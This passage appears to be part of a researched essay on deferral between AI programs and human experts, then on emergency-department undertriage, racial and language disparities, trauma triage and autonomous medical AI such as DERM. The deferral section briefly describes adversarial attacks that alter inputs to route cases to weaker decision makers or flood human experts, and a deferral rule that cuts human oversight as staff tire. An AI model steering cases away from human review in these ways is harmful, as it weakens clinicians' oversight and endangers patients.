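Raghu and colleagues found in 2019 that "optimal triage" cut the error rate to about 3.5%, below that of the doctors or the algorithm alone. This finding is still a standard argument for splitting cases between them. The figure is too old to show how well current software reads retinas, but their method of testing the split is still instructive.

The researchers' ideal benchmark ranked the photographs by the true gap between the doctors' error rate and the algorithm's on each one. They could calculate this gap because doctors had already discussed every test photograph and agreed on a grade. A clinic has no such grade for a new patient, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the doctor or the algorithm to grade the photograph.

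Raghu and colleagues also tried two rankings that a clinic could use. For one, they trained two extra networks to predict where the algorithm and the doctors would go wrong. The other used only the algorithm's uncertainty, m(1 − m), which is largest when its predicted probability m is one half. Both did better than doctors alone or the algorithm alone, though the ideal ranking beat the predicted one by a wide margin. They could pick out 35% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors using the uncertainty measure, and 44% using the extra networks.

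The experiment favoured the split in other ways too. Raghu and colleagues found the best share of photographs to automate by trying different values and measuring the error at each. They assumed that all the effort saved on the automated photographs would go to the rest, which therefore got more opinions each. They drew those opinions from grades the doctors had already given, so no doctor worked through a pile with the easy images removed. The 3.5% is best understood as what good sorting could achieve, and a clinic should expect worse results.

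### From the formula to a trained program

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it in small steps that each reduce the loss. They can't do this with the loss above, because it counts whole errors and so changes in jumps. They use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version gives the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. Training rewards this output whenever the person answered the case correctly.

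They proved that their surrogate is *consistent*, which means that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it produces the optimal rule. This was an advance because the original loss from Madras and colleagues lacks this property. But data and models are limited in practice, and later work has found several gaps between the proof and the rules developers actually get.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports Verma and Nalisnick's finding that the Mozannar and Sontag surrogate loss gives miscalibrated estimates of the person's chance of being right. The estimates have no upper bound, so they can exceed 100%. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) states that several widely used surrogates also lack a property called realizable consistency. When the model is limited in form, minimising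 one of these surrogates may fail to find a model that would make no errors when paired with the person, even if such a model is available.

When a program can defer to any of several experts, its training can also concentrate on the wrong cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* examines a common training objective, called a surrogate, that adds a reward for every expert who was right. If six out of eight experts answered a training case correctly, that case gets seven times its normal weight. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so the training gives too little weight to borderline cases, where the choice between program and person matters most. The paper's remedy is to estimate each expert's reliability separately from the answer itself.

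### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A classifier divides 100% probability among a fixed set of answers, even when an image is unlike anything in its training data, and one answer may still receive nearly all of it. Recalibrating on familiar cases won't necessarily fix this. The consistency proofs don't help either, because they apply only when new cases resemble the training cases.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* gives a condition under which raising the confidence threshold is safe. Accuracy on the cases a program keeps will rise steadily with the threshold if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. Ronald Doku, who wrote the paper, concedes that this amounts to requiring that "confidence means what it should". The condition is useful because a developer can check it on cases held back from training.

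Doku's experiments with film ratings show how deferring based on a program's confidence can fail. The program predicted how many stars a user would give a film, and its confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had for that user and that film. For users it had never seen before, the typical error fell steadily as the program abstained more, from 1.057 stars when it rated every film to 1.012 when it abstained on the least certain quarter of cases. Doku then trained the program on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Abstaining on a tenth of the cases cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but abstaining on a quarter raised it to 1.035. The program had plenty of data on the users it was most confident about, but their tastes had changed. Training five copies of the model and abstaining where they disagreed worked much better, though not perfectly.

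Training a separate program to recognise exceptional cases has a similar weakness. Doku defined exceptions as the 5% of training predictions with the largest errors. On later ratings, 14% of predictions had errors that large. The detector's score for telling exceptions from ordinary cases fell from 0.71 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A program can also pass Doku's check and still be of little use. When he had one assign 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, accuracy rose with confidence, as it should. The program was right 93% of the time when its confidence was above 0.8, but only 3% of cases scored that high. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 23% of cases, but accuracy fell to 64%.

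Other failures are deliberate. Montreuil (2026) warns in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that attackers may alter inputs so that cases go to a weaker decision maker, or flood the human experts with work. He has proved that a defended system can recover the optimal rule even under attack, but he says current deferral methods generally lack reliability guarantees and perform worse when the data change.

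### Groups on which the program is worse

Abstaining can raise a program's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid with a tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

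On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but results for the worst-served group varied. In a hair-colour recognition task, accuracy for that group fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about its members the more confident it was. On the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened.

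Abstaining can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model gets 40 cases in a group of 100 right and 60 wrong, and is confident about 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it abstains whenever it isn't confident, its accuracy on the cases it still answers drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining raises accuracy for a group if the model was right more than half the time before any abstention, and lowers it otherwise.

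They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to do about equally well on every group from the start, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and organisations often lack that information or may not collect it. Without it, an organisation can still expect better average accuracy among the cases its program keeps, but it can't guarantee an improvement for any particular group.

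Jones and colleagues measured only the cases that the program decided. Whether the whole system treats a group worse also depends on who decides the deferred cases. Madras and colleagues point out that if that person is biased against the group, a less biased program should defer fewer of the group's cases.

### Missing human answers

To estimate a person's chance of being right on a case, a developer needs that person's past answers to similar cases and the correct answers. Many methods for teams require every member's answer to every training case. Few organisations have such records, because they normally have only one person review each case.

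Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, designed a method that needs only one person's answer per case. It trains a single model of the whole team, which predicts whether a given analyst would be right about a given transaction. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. They show that the separately trained parts approach the optimal rule as data accumulate, which means that guarantee can hold even when records are incomplete. But if the old system always gave foreign transactions to the same two analysts, the model has no records of how the others would do on them, and its predictions there are guesses. Once the program takes over a type of case completely, no new human answers are recorded for it, and often the correct outcomes aren't recorded either.

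The optimal rule also sets no limit on workload. If one analyst is better than the program and all the other analysts, the rule sends that analyst every case. Alves and colleagues therefore assign cases in batches, giving each analyst no more than they can handle that day.

They also criticise training the program and the deferral rule together, as Mozannar and Sontag do. Joint training doesn't penalise the program for mistakes on cases it defers, so it can specialise in the rest. But if half the staff are ill one morning, the program has to decide cases that its training allowed it to be bad at. A program trained separately from the deferral rule at least learns to attempt every case.

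The analysts in this test were simulated because nobody has published a large data set with several people's answers to each case. The field has relied heavily on simulated experts. Mozannar and Sontag, for example, simulated an expert who classified some types of image perfectly and guessed at the others. Madras and colleagues simulated decision makers, including one who was highly biased and one who was inconsistent. Such experts are as accurate at the end of a day's work as at the start, and they perform equally well whatever mix of cases they get.

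### How deferral changes the person's work

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested that last assumption. They first looked at which cases programs defer under three methods. Selective Prediction is close to Chow's rule and uses only the program's confidence. Compare Confidence, which comes from Raghu and colleagues, compares that confidence with a prediction of human error. Realizable Surrogate trains the program and the deferral rule together.

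Pesenti and colleagues used four data sets. The first was a set of chest X-rays, on which the program had to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Only 3.21% of the training images showed one. For the other three (galaxies, tweets and everyday photographs), they removed training examples to make one class rarer, then measured how much of the human queue that class took up. Coverage was 90% in all the results below.

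| Method | Pneumothorax images deferred | Pneumothorax images kept by the program | Rarer class's share of queue: galaxies | Tweets | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Prediction | 48.3% | 51.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% |
| Compare Confidence | 46% | 54% | 45.9% → 67.4% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 6.5% → 33.0% |
| Realizable Surrogate | 38.1% | 61.9% | 51.3% → 89.7% | 47.2% → 92.5% | 5.6% → 29.9% |

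The programs deferred about 10% of all the X-rays but between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung, so their sorting did reflect that these images were harder. The other 52% to 62% of collapsed lungs, depending on the method, were left to automation. If each of those patients needed a radiologist, these were all sorting errors, but they weren't all missed diagnoses, because the program may have labelled many of the images correctly. A hospital that defers 10% of its X-rays therefore can't assume that radiologists will see most of the dangerous ones.

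Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an unbalanced queue affects the people working through it. They recruited 300 people online and kept the data from 226, excluding those who had left the browser tab more than once. Each participant classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The researchers drew the images from those the Realizable Surrogate method had deferred and removed poor-quality and ambiguous ones. One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth. Participants got no feedback on their answers during the task.

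People did worse on whichever type was more common in their queue. On smooth galaxies, accuracy was 72% in the balanced group and 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones. Average accuracy over all images was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. In the statistical model, the groups did not differ significantly overall, but they differed very clearly in how they did on each type of galaxy.

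Earlier research on visual search would suggest the opposite result, with people doing worse on the rarer type. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suspect a *test-taker's effect* instead. A student who has answered "A" to five questions in a row may start to doubt the sixth "A", because exams don't usually have such runs. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. This did not happen in the balanced group. Accuracy also stayed level throughout the session, which makes fatigue or slow learning an unlikely explanation.

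The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and its data come from members of the public looking at galaxies. A radiologist searching for a rare tumour may still show the prevalence effect. Either way, the mix of cases in the queue affects how well people judge them, and the usual theory of deferral does not account for that.

In the earlier X-ray example, the radiologist's 92% presumably came from an ordinary mixture of images. If a lopsided queue lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, as it did for smooth galaxies, the radiologist would be right 82% of the time and the program, at 85%, would be the better choice. The rule would still defer to the radiologist based on the old figure. The formula remains correct if the hospital measures the radiologist's accuracy on the queue that the rule produces. But updating the rule changes the queue again, and the consistency proofs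 don't cover this feedback loop. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that their queue may be lopsided, which is easy to do, though they haven't tested whether it works.

### Expert drift

People's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An estimate averaged over the whole day would understate their accuracy in the early morning and overstate it in the late morning.

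Their version of the optimal rule compares the program's chance of being right with the person's chance at that moment. The program estimates the person's chance from their most recent results and from what it has learned about how accuracy usually changes over a session. They tested it on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a standard system that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy also improved in a test on chest X-rays, but the radiologist was simulated and the researchers deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue.

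Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, for instance when their accuracy suddenly dropped. But feedback requires somebody to establish the correct answer, which in medicine can take far longer than a shift.

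The optimal rule still works when a person's reliability changes, if the program has an accurate measure of that reliability at each moment. But under this rule, identical X-rays can go to a radiologist at nine and to the program at noon, and the program takes over more cases as the staff tire. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces human oversight just when the program may be making mistakes, and they want experts to be able to override it. They also point out that the program gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it has nearly stopped deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered after lunch, so they suggest that it occasionally defer a case to check.

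## Undertriage in emergency departments

Any rule for handing cases to people depends on an estimate of which cases need a person. In American emergency departments, a nurse makes that estimate soon after the patient arrives, usually under time pressure. Researchers have compared millions of these estimates with the care the patients later received.

### Four questions, five levels

Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that two emergency physicians began developing in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions to answer in order.

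The nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate lifesaving treatment, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. The nurse then asks whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Any of these means level 2. For everybody else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will use. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Two different blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count. Finally, the nurse checks whether the patient's vital signs are worrying, for example an adult heart rate above 100, and if so considers a more urgent level.

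The nurse has the patient's account, a brief look at them and usually a set of vital signs, but no test results. The vital signs can mislead, for example when age or drugs taken for other conditions keep an older patient from showing the usual responses to serious illness.

The index therefore defines a hard case by danger at levels 1 and 2, and by how much work the patient will make for the department at levels 3 to 5. The handbook cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and one in which their accuracy on the second question was about 43%.

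### What the level changes

Triage scales in Australia, Canada and Britain set target times for seeing a doctor, but the American index does not. It ranks patients, and each one's wait depends on who else is there. According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, 50% to 70% of patients are assigned to level 3 and face long waits, while departments often send less urgent patients to a separate, faster stream. A patient with a serious illness can therefore wait longer at level 3 than someone with a sprained ankle at level 4.

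The triage level also affects where patients go and who treats them. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* describes a hospital in St Paul, Minnesota, with a fast-track area of five beds with recliners. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners run the area and involve a doctor from the main department in more complex cases. The researchers worry about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. A clinician may order fewer tests for a patient because the patient is in the fast-track area.

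In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer undertriaged patients waited for care. They studied 5,929 adults with one of three emergencies at 21 hospitals in northern California. Patients with a torn aorta whom nurses had undertriaged waited about 46 minutes for a doctor to order a scan, compared with 37 minutes for those rated correctly. The undertriaged patients also spent about an hour longer in the department before going to definitive care. For undertriaged patients with a bleed around the brain, the scan order was delayed by only 2.4 minutes, which may not matter clinically, but the order for blood pressure drugs was delayed by 33 minutes.

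Undertriage made almost no difference to the third group, patients with a major heart attack. All 21 departments had a protocol under which triage nurses arranged a rapid electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for patients who might be having a heart attack. The typical order came within five minutes whether or not the nurse had chosen the right level. About 16% of these patients were in level 3, but they could still get a rapid electrocardiogram because the protocol didn't depend on the level.

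The study included only patients whose condition the department had diagnosed, so it leaves out anyone with a torn aorta whom staff rated as non-urgent and sent home undiagnosed. This is an example of verification bias.

### Working out the right level afterwards

To find mistakes across millions of visits, researchers need a definition of the correct triage level that a computer can apply to medical records. For *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) had five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses write one. It determines the correct level afterwards, from whether the patient received treatments that indicate critical illness and how many resources the patient used.

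| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient later had | Overtriage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical treatment |
| 2 | A lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | A lifesaving intervention or other critical treatment at any time | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Two or more kinds of resource, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
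| 5 | Any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | Not possible |

Clinicians then reviewed 200 randomly chosen records without knowing the computer's answer, and agreed with it in 96% of them.

The researchers applied the definition to 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had undertriaged 3.3% of the patients and overtriaged 28.9%. The 3.3% is a share of all patients, most of whom were not critically ill and so could not be dangerously undertriaged. Among patients who needed a critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% in levels 1 or 2, so they missed about 34%.

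The lane error rate was far lower, at about 1.3%, even though levels 3 to 5 held a third of the critically ill patients. Of the roughly 4.35 million visits at those levels, the researchers classed 57,794 as "meaningful" undertriage, mostly patients who later needed a critical treatment.

Not every error in the 3.3% was serious. Many of the undertriaged patients in level 3 needed concentrated sugar by drip, and about half of those were taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs. Many of the sickest patients counted as undertriaged because they were in level 2 instead of level 1, but level 2 still gets priority. However, about 14% of the sickest group were in level 3 or a less urgent level. The researchers' examples of critically ill patients with low ratings include stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but whom nurses had put in level 4.

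The same 21 departments did worse with children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covered 1,016,816 visits and found that nurses rated 34.1% correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. The overtriage partly reflects reasonable caution. The current handbook tells nurses to consider level 2 or 3 for a child who has a high fever with no obvious cause, and many such children turn out to need very little care.

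Definitions of mistriage sometimes count a nurse's decision as an error even though the nurse followed the triage handbook. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied visits for mental and behavioural health at 15 American emergency departments. They had complete data on 74,564 visits, and classed 57% as overtriage and 8% as undertriage. But the handbook recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others. If a nurse follows it and assigns level 2 to a suicidal teenager with normal vital signs, no severe pain and no need for emergency drugs, the study counts the teenager as overtriaged.

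### Care that never happened

All these definitions treat the care a patient received as evidence of the care they needed. If a low rating leads staff to do less, the lack of tests and treatment will make the rating look correct.

Suppose a nurse puts a woman with an unusual heart attack in level 4. A busy clinician, seeing a level 4 patient, orders one X-ray and sends her home. She used one resource and was not admitted, so the computer records a correct rating. If she dies at home that night, the record doesn't change, because the definition counts only deaths in the department. It also leaves out anyone who gave up waiting and left before seeing a clinician, and long waits are exactly what undertriage causes. (A person whom a chatbot advises to stay at home may leave no hospital record at all.)

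The definitions can also exaggerate undertriage because they measure triage against perfect prediction of what the patient would need. A patient may be stable at triage and deteriorate two hours later for reasons no nurse could have foreseen, so some of the measured undertriage is nobody's fault.

Two studies of race and triage show how much findings about undertriage depend on treating care as a measure of need. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied one urban teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, repeated the analysis on 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in the same region. Both compared patients who came in with one of the same five complaints: chest pain, shortness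 of breath, abdominal pain, nausea or vomiting, and falls. Both measured how much doctors did for each patient by the billing units that American hospitals assign to physicians' work.

In both studies, nurses generally gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent ratings than White patients with the same complaint. In the larger study, 27.2% of White patients were rated level 2, compared with 23.1% of Black patients and 18.6% of Hispanic patients. The two studies had opposite results for doctors' work. For chest pain, doctors at the single hospital averaged 3.35 units of work for Black patients and 3.56 for White patients, while doctors at the seven hospitals averaged 4.32 and 3.55.

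If the care patients received is a good measure of need, nurses at the seven hospitals underrated Black patients who turned out to need more, while nurses at the single hospital were right to give Black patients lower ratings because those patients needed less. But doctors at the single hospital may have undertreated Black patients for the same reasons that nurses underrated them, which would make the low ratings look accurate when they weren't. Billing data can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on what staff chose to do, such as deaths or later diagnoses at any hospital.

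A program trained to predict how much care patients receive would count any shortfall in care as lower need. In the 2023 study, Joseph and colleagues hope machine learning could make triage fairer, but warn that models trained on biased records could reproduce the disparities.

### Who gets too low a rating

Among the California adults, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, after adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other factors. They also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Undertriage was more common among Black, Hispanic and Asian children than among White children in the 2024 study of the same departments.

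The Minnesota researchers compared 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by White patients, matched on sex, age group, insurance, time of arrival, complaint and whether any vital sign was abnormal. Staff sent 22.6% of the Black patients to the fast-track area and 18.5% of the White patients. According to the paper's summary, "high-acuity" Black patients were 40% more likely to go there.

That figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.40, which overstates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is fairly common. In the whole sample, for example, the odds ratio was 1.28, but 22.6% is only 22% more than 18.5%. The uncertainty around the 1.40 is also wide, from 1.05 to 1.87. "High-acuity" meant levels 1 to 3, but the group contained nobody in level 1 and one person in level 2. The rest were in level 3, which the hospital's own rules allowed in the fast-track area. The study is decent evidence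 that staff used their discretion differently for Black and White patients, but it doesn't show that they sent critically ill people to the fast-track area, because nobody checked which patients belonged in the main department.

At one children's emergency department, children whose families preferred a language other than English were also undertriaged more often. *Undertriage for Children With Caregivers Preferring Languages Other Than English* (Rojas, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023) examined 114,266 visits triaged to levels 4 and 5 for signs that the child had needed more care, such as admission or a return visit that ended in admission (Medical Xpress, 2023). The undertriage rates were 3.7% for English-speaking families, 4.6% for Spanish-speaking families and 5.9% for speakers of other languages (American Academy of Pediatrics).

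Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, found a similar pattern for language but a very different one for race. Compared with Black children at their trauma and referral centre, White children had about twice the odds of undertriage and Hispanic children had 1.7 times the odds. They counted a child as undertriaged if the child was rated level 4 or 5 but was later admitted or needed oxygen, intravenous drugs or drugs inhaled as a mist.

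| | Patients | Undertriage of Black patients, compared with White | Undertriage when the language isn't English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sax and colleagues, 2023 | Adults, 21 departments | 18.5% higher risk | 5% lower risk |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Children with behavioural symptoms, 15 departments | 28% higher odds | 31% higher odds (Spanish) |
| Rojas and colleagues | Children in levels 4 and 5, one department | Not compared | 30% higher odds (Spanish), 60% (other) |
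| Berkowitz and colleagues | Children, one trauma centre | About half the odds | 60% higher odds (Spanish), 50% (other) |

The adjusted odds for the behavioural visits come from a summary by ALiEM, an emergency medicine education site.

The 2025 result may be a real local difference, but the choice of measure could also produce it. If 100 of 1,000 children are seriously ill and nurses miss 10 of them, the undertriage rate is 1% and the missed share, meaning the share of seriously ill children who are missed, is 10%. If only 50 of another 1,000 are seriously ill and nurses miss 8, the undertriage rate is lower, at 0.8%, but the missed share is higher, at 16%. If Black families at this hospital more often brought in children with minor problems, perhaps because they had less access to a family doctor, Black children could have a low undertriage rate and still a high missed share. The published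 abstract doesn't give the missed share for each racial group.

### Four explanations for the gaps

The groups may have different illnesses, and age explains part of the gap. Chest pain is more worrying in older people, and White patients in the seven-hospital study had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. When the comparison was limited to people under 50, the difference in average chest pain rating between White and Hispanic patients shrank from 0.13 of a level to 0.10. The California results are harder to explain by differences in illness. If Black patients were just less ill, nurses would overtriage them more often and undertriage them less. Instead, nurses overtriaged and undertriaged them more often, which suggests that nurses assess Black patients less accurately as well as, or instead of, consistently rating them too low.

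The definition of undertriage counts an injected psychiatric drug as a critical treatment. If staff sedate agitated Black men more readily than other patients, some of those men would appear in the data as undertriaged when the real problem was the sedation. The published figures don't separate these cases.

A second explanation is the discretion that the index gives nurses. Nurses must judge who is "high risk", and even when a vital sign is abnormal, they only have to reconsider their decision. Undertriage rates varied threefold among the California hospitals, though all used the same index and belonged to the same organisation. In Minnesota, use of the fast-track area differed by race among level 3 patients, for whom the nurse had a real choice, but not among patients in levels 4 and 5, for whom it was the obvious place to go. This fits the discretion explanation well, though differences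 in illness that the matching missed would also matter most among borderline patients.

Replacing the index might not help. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites evidence that Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to go to lower-acuity areas even in hospitals that don't rely on the index.

Language is the third possible explanation. Using an interpreter can take up much of the triage time, so nurses may shorten the interview or ask a relative to translate, and miss something important. The studies of children support this, and in the children's department that Rojas and colleagues studied, the gaps remained after adjustment for insurance, how the child arrived and which nurse did the rating. But doctors have the same difficulty and may compensate by ordering more tests. In the seven-hospital study, patients with chest pain whose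 main language wasn't English got slightly less urgent ratings but much more physician work, 4.38 units against 3.70. Some of that extra work may reflect the doctor's uncertainty rather than a sicker patient.

Language can't account for all of the undertriage, since about 89% of the Black patients in that study spoke English as their main language. In California, adults who mainly spoke another language had slightly less undertriage than English speakers, so the effect of language may depend on how a hospital provides interpreters, or on whether the patient is a child whose parent does the talking.

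Crowding is the last possible cause. The Emergency Nurses Association says that nurses have tended to choose a level according to how many beds are free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient. The 2023 edition of its triage handbook removed wording that encouraged this. The pandemic provided a rough test, because visits to the California departments fell by 16% in 2020. The risk of overtriage dropped that year, but the risk of undertriage barely changed. Much else changed in 2020, so this doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't support the idea that crowding causes most undertriage. Crowding also can't easily explain a racial gap within one hospital at the same time of day, unless busy nurses rely more on stereotypes.

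Discretion and language are the best-supported causes. They overlap, since a nurse who can't follow what a patient is saying has to rely more on impressions. None of these studies can show how much of any gap comes from each cause.

### Why trauma teams accept false alarms

In trauma care, the balance between overtriage and undertriage is an explicit choice. A needless alert takes a surgeon and several nurses away from other work for a while, but a missed one can leave a patient bleeding internally with no surgeon in the room.

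Suppose a hospital considers a missed severe injury 20 times as bad as a needless alert. It should then call the full team whenever the chance of severe injury is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. For patients right at that threshold, the team will be called needlessly 20 times for each time it is needed, and calling it will still be the right choice. The Norwegian criteria described earlier make a roughly similar trade-off, with more than four false alarms for each severely injured patient they flagged.

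Even so, the American College of Surgeons' 5% ceiling for undertriage is hard to meet. The Norwegian criteria missed 11.5% of severe injuries, and the five Swedish hospitals met the ceiling only with their old criteria and on the more lenient measure.

Children can be undertriaged before they reach the hospital. In *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, 22 of 94 badly injured children (23.4%) went first to a nearer hospital or health centre, although the trauma centre was at most 30 minutes away. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 15% to 33%. The figure measures the choice of destination, so it isn't directly comparable with the Swedish and Norwegian figures. More than half of the 22 travelled with a critical care crew, so someone had evidently recognised that they were seriously hurt.

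An ordinary emergency department can't copy the trauma approach by moving more people up a level. A trauma alert brings extra staff to the patient, but a level 2 rating only moves the patient ahead of others in the same queue, and it loses its value if too many patients have it. Children's behavioural visits may already show this. *Association Between Triage Score and Resource Use for Children* (Foster, Ormseth and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey in which nurses had put nearly half of these children in levels 1 or 2. After adjustment, those children saw a clinician no sooner than those in levels 4 and 5. For children with other complaints, only 9% of whom were in the top two levels, an urgent rating shortened the wait by about 19%. The survey sampled only 504 behavioural visits, so it could have missed a modest difference.

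## Medical AI that decides who sees a clinician

Patients in those emergency departments nearly always saw a clinician eventually, however low the nurse's rating, unless they gave up and went home. Some medical software removes that second check by clearing smears, moles or mammograms that no clinician then examines. Whether this is safe depends on how many serious cases the software clears, which nobody can know unless the missed cases come to light in some other way.

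### Cervical smears that nobody needed to read

Cervical screening laboratories faced this problem about twenty years ago. A technician called a cytoscreener normally searched each whole slide for abnormal cells. The FocalPoint system, made by the American company Becton Dickinson, ranked slides by how abnormal they looked and marked about a fifth of them "no further review", meaning nobody needed to read them. On the other slides it picked out the suspicious areas, and the cytoscreener examined those on an automated microscope.

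*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested this system and a rival in a randomised trial in Greater Manchester. For 48,271 of the 72,837 women in the trial, staff read the slide both by hand and with the software's help, and doctors acted on the worse result. The manual reading could therefore still catch an abnormal slide that the software had cleared.

FocalPoint marked 22% of slides "no further review". These slides contained only 3.1% of the disease that the trial detected (moderate precancerous changes or worse), whereas random selection would have put 22% of it there. About 1.5% of the women whose slides had both readings turned out to have such disease, so roughly 2 in every 1,000 cleared slides would have come from a woman with it. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the trial's results don't include disease that both readings missed.

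Software-assisted reading of the other slides was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for the same range of disease, and 5% less sensitive for severe changes or worse. In most of the missed cases, the software had shown the cytoscreener the abnormal area, but the cytoscreener had not recognised it. Cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the software, but generally found the work more monotonous. It isn't possible to tell from the trial whether speed, boredom or the loss of the surrounding view caused the misses.

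Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation overall, although they judged the "no further review" option very reliable. They thought this option would save money even if laboratories still did some quick manual rechecking of slides for quality control. A laboratory that audited only its unread slides would have found few errors and concluded that automation was safe, while missing more disease among the slides that people did read. An organisation that automates its easy cases therefore also needs to measure how well its staff do on the rest, particularly if the same software has changed how they work.

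### How DERM discharges a patient

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, is a program that assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. In the NHS it mostly handles patients whom a GP has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes the process. A member of staff photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and DERM suggests a diagnosis. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. The patient receives the result, with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes.

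This practice, called *autonomous discharge*, is spreading. West Middlesex University Hospital in London began using it in July 2025 (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, 2025). By October 2026, DERM was in use at 18 NHS trusts in the south-east of England (Stanciuc, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, 2026).

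Dermatologists are in short supply, and only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, which would give dermatologists more time for everyone else.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, at first wanted more research. Its draft guidance raised concerns about missed or delayed cancer diagnoses when DERM works alone. Stakeholders challenged how the committee had reached its view, and a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for such decisions. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals collect further evidence. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a *second read*, in which a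 clinician reviews DERM's result, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it works locally.

### What lies behind the 97%

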